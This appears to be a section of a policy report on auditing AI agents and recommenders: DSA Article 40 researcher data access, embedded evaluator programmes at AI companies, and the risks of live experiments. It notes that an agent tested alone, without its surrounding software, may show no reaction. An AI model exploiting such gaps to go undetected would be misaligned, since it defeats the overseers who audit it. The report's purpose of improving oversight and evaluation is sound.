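The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has stricter rules for platforms and search engines that reach at least about a tenth of the EU population each month. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to these companies' data. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's Policy Paper 14, one covers information already public on the platform, and the other can cover non-public material such as personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. Recommendation histories could show what a recommender did for each user, which public posts and view counts would rarely reveal. With matching usage data, these histories would bring a researcher to the second row of the table.

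Researchers need "vetted" status to get non-public data. According to the European Commission (2025), they must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator assesses the application and then asks the platform for the data. Coimisiún na Meán does this for the many platforms based in Ireland (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). Further steps can include amendment requests, mediation and a legal challenge by the platform, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Researchers can also lose access later.

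The route opened on 28 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A day later, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained access. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), members of one team describe applying for TikTok data on the opening day and being rejected in February on five of seven points. The regulator found, among other things, that they had not proved their status or sufficiently shown that they could keep the data secure.

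Even a successful applicant may not get records in a useful form. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the detailed rules under it define "data", and argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering aggregated, predefined datasets. Such datasets would hide most of the chance variation in each user's content.

The Commission found that X had blocked researchers from accessing public data through narrow eligibility rules, delays and tight quotas, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

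In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers should therefore be able to use Article 40 to study a general-purpose AI system as well as recommenders.

Article 40 gives researchers access to data only. It does not oblige a platform to change a feed, add a probe or suspend a system for them. But the detailed rules mention the results of A/B tests as an example of data that researchers can request. In these tests, a company shows different versions to randomly chosen users. If a platform has already randomised the relevant action, its records could provide the evidence a probe would, without a new experiment.

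Regulators may be able to obtain more. In October 2026, TikTok, X and Meta lost a challenge to the UK regulator Ofcom's power to demand data about how they moderate harmful content, according to Hudson (2026), *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*. That ruling also concerned supplying information, not experimenting on the platforms.

### What AI companies allow outside assessors to do

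Some AI companies voluntarily give outside assessors internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

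Redactions can leave readers unable to check a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, but a claim about hidden control would be just as hard to check if the gain, the setpoint or the record of version changes were missing.

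In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, and can run some of its own tests on them and read transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce will publish which ones OpenAI refuses.

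Under these arrangements, assessors can experiment on models as well as observe them. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR, for example, can sample versions saved during a training run and design its own tests to draw out misbehaviour. But the OpenAI assessments initially focus on models during training and internal use. Neither company has announced that assessors may change what a live product does for its customers.

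An assessor with a copy of an agent can test for reaction without affecting anyone, by feeding it invented usage figures. They may also be able to test for adaptation by placing the agent in a simulated environment and changing the effect of its actions. But they can't learn from the copy how real users respond to the agent's content, which they need to know to support a claim of influence or opposition. The copy must also include the software around the model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effects of that software. For example, if a separate program monitors usage and adjusts the model's instructions, the model might show no reaction when tested alone.

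Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories called for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions to protect customers' sensitive data. Those exceptions are reasonable, but an investigator often needs records of how customers behave to detect a feedback loop. As a compromise, the investigator could write the analysis, run it on the company's computers and take away only the estimates.

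### The risks of experimenting on a live system

A probe deliberately changes what people see, and a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few of them. If one extra unit of gripping content raises average usage by half a minute, one user in a hundred might be staying in the app for another 50 minutes while everyone else is unaffected. An investigator therefore needs to monitor the most affected users during the experiment and decide beforehand which results would be reason to stop it.

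The operator could also toss a coin each day between the usual feed and one that is a unit duller, instead of adding and removing a unit of gripping content. The probe itself would then never make anyone's feed more gripping, but its standard deviation would fall from 1 to 0.5, and detecting the effect would take about 125 days instead of 32. If the investigator can analyse users' records separately, randomising individual users is much faster, and each person would need to take part for only a few days.

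Suspending a system can do more harm than probing it. Turning off an entertainment recommender for a day is probably safe for most people. If the system also filters posts that encourage self-harm, even a short suspension could be dangerous, so an investigator should rely on past outages or tests on a copy instead.

Privacy law may also restrict such experiments. The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that showing someone particular content through a recommender may count as an automated "decision" under EU data protection law, notably when it can have serious consequences for them. The law restricts fully automated decisions of this kind, and choosing the content at random would not obviously avoid the restriction.

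Asking for consent is the simplest protection, and the 2020 Facebook experiment shows that researchers can recruit consenting users in large numbers. But volunteers may respond differently from other users, and people may use their feed differently if they know it is part of an experiment. Investigators can reduce this problem by explaining the range of possible changes in advance without revealing which one a person will receive on a given day.

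Companies already run randomised tests on their users for commercial reasons, and an agent that explores does so continually. This weakens the objection that an audit would disturb people who are otherwise left alone, though it doesn't make every audit acceptable. An investigator could reasonably start with existing logs and past A/B tests, then test a copy of the agent, and probe the live system only if resolving the remaining uncertainty would change what an overseer does.
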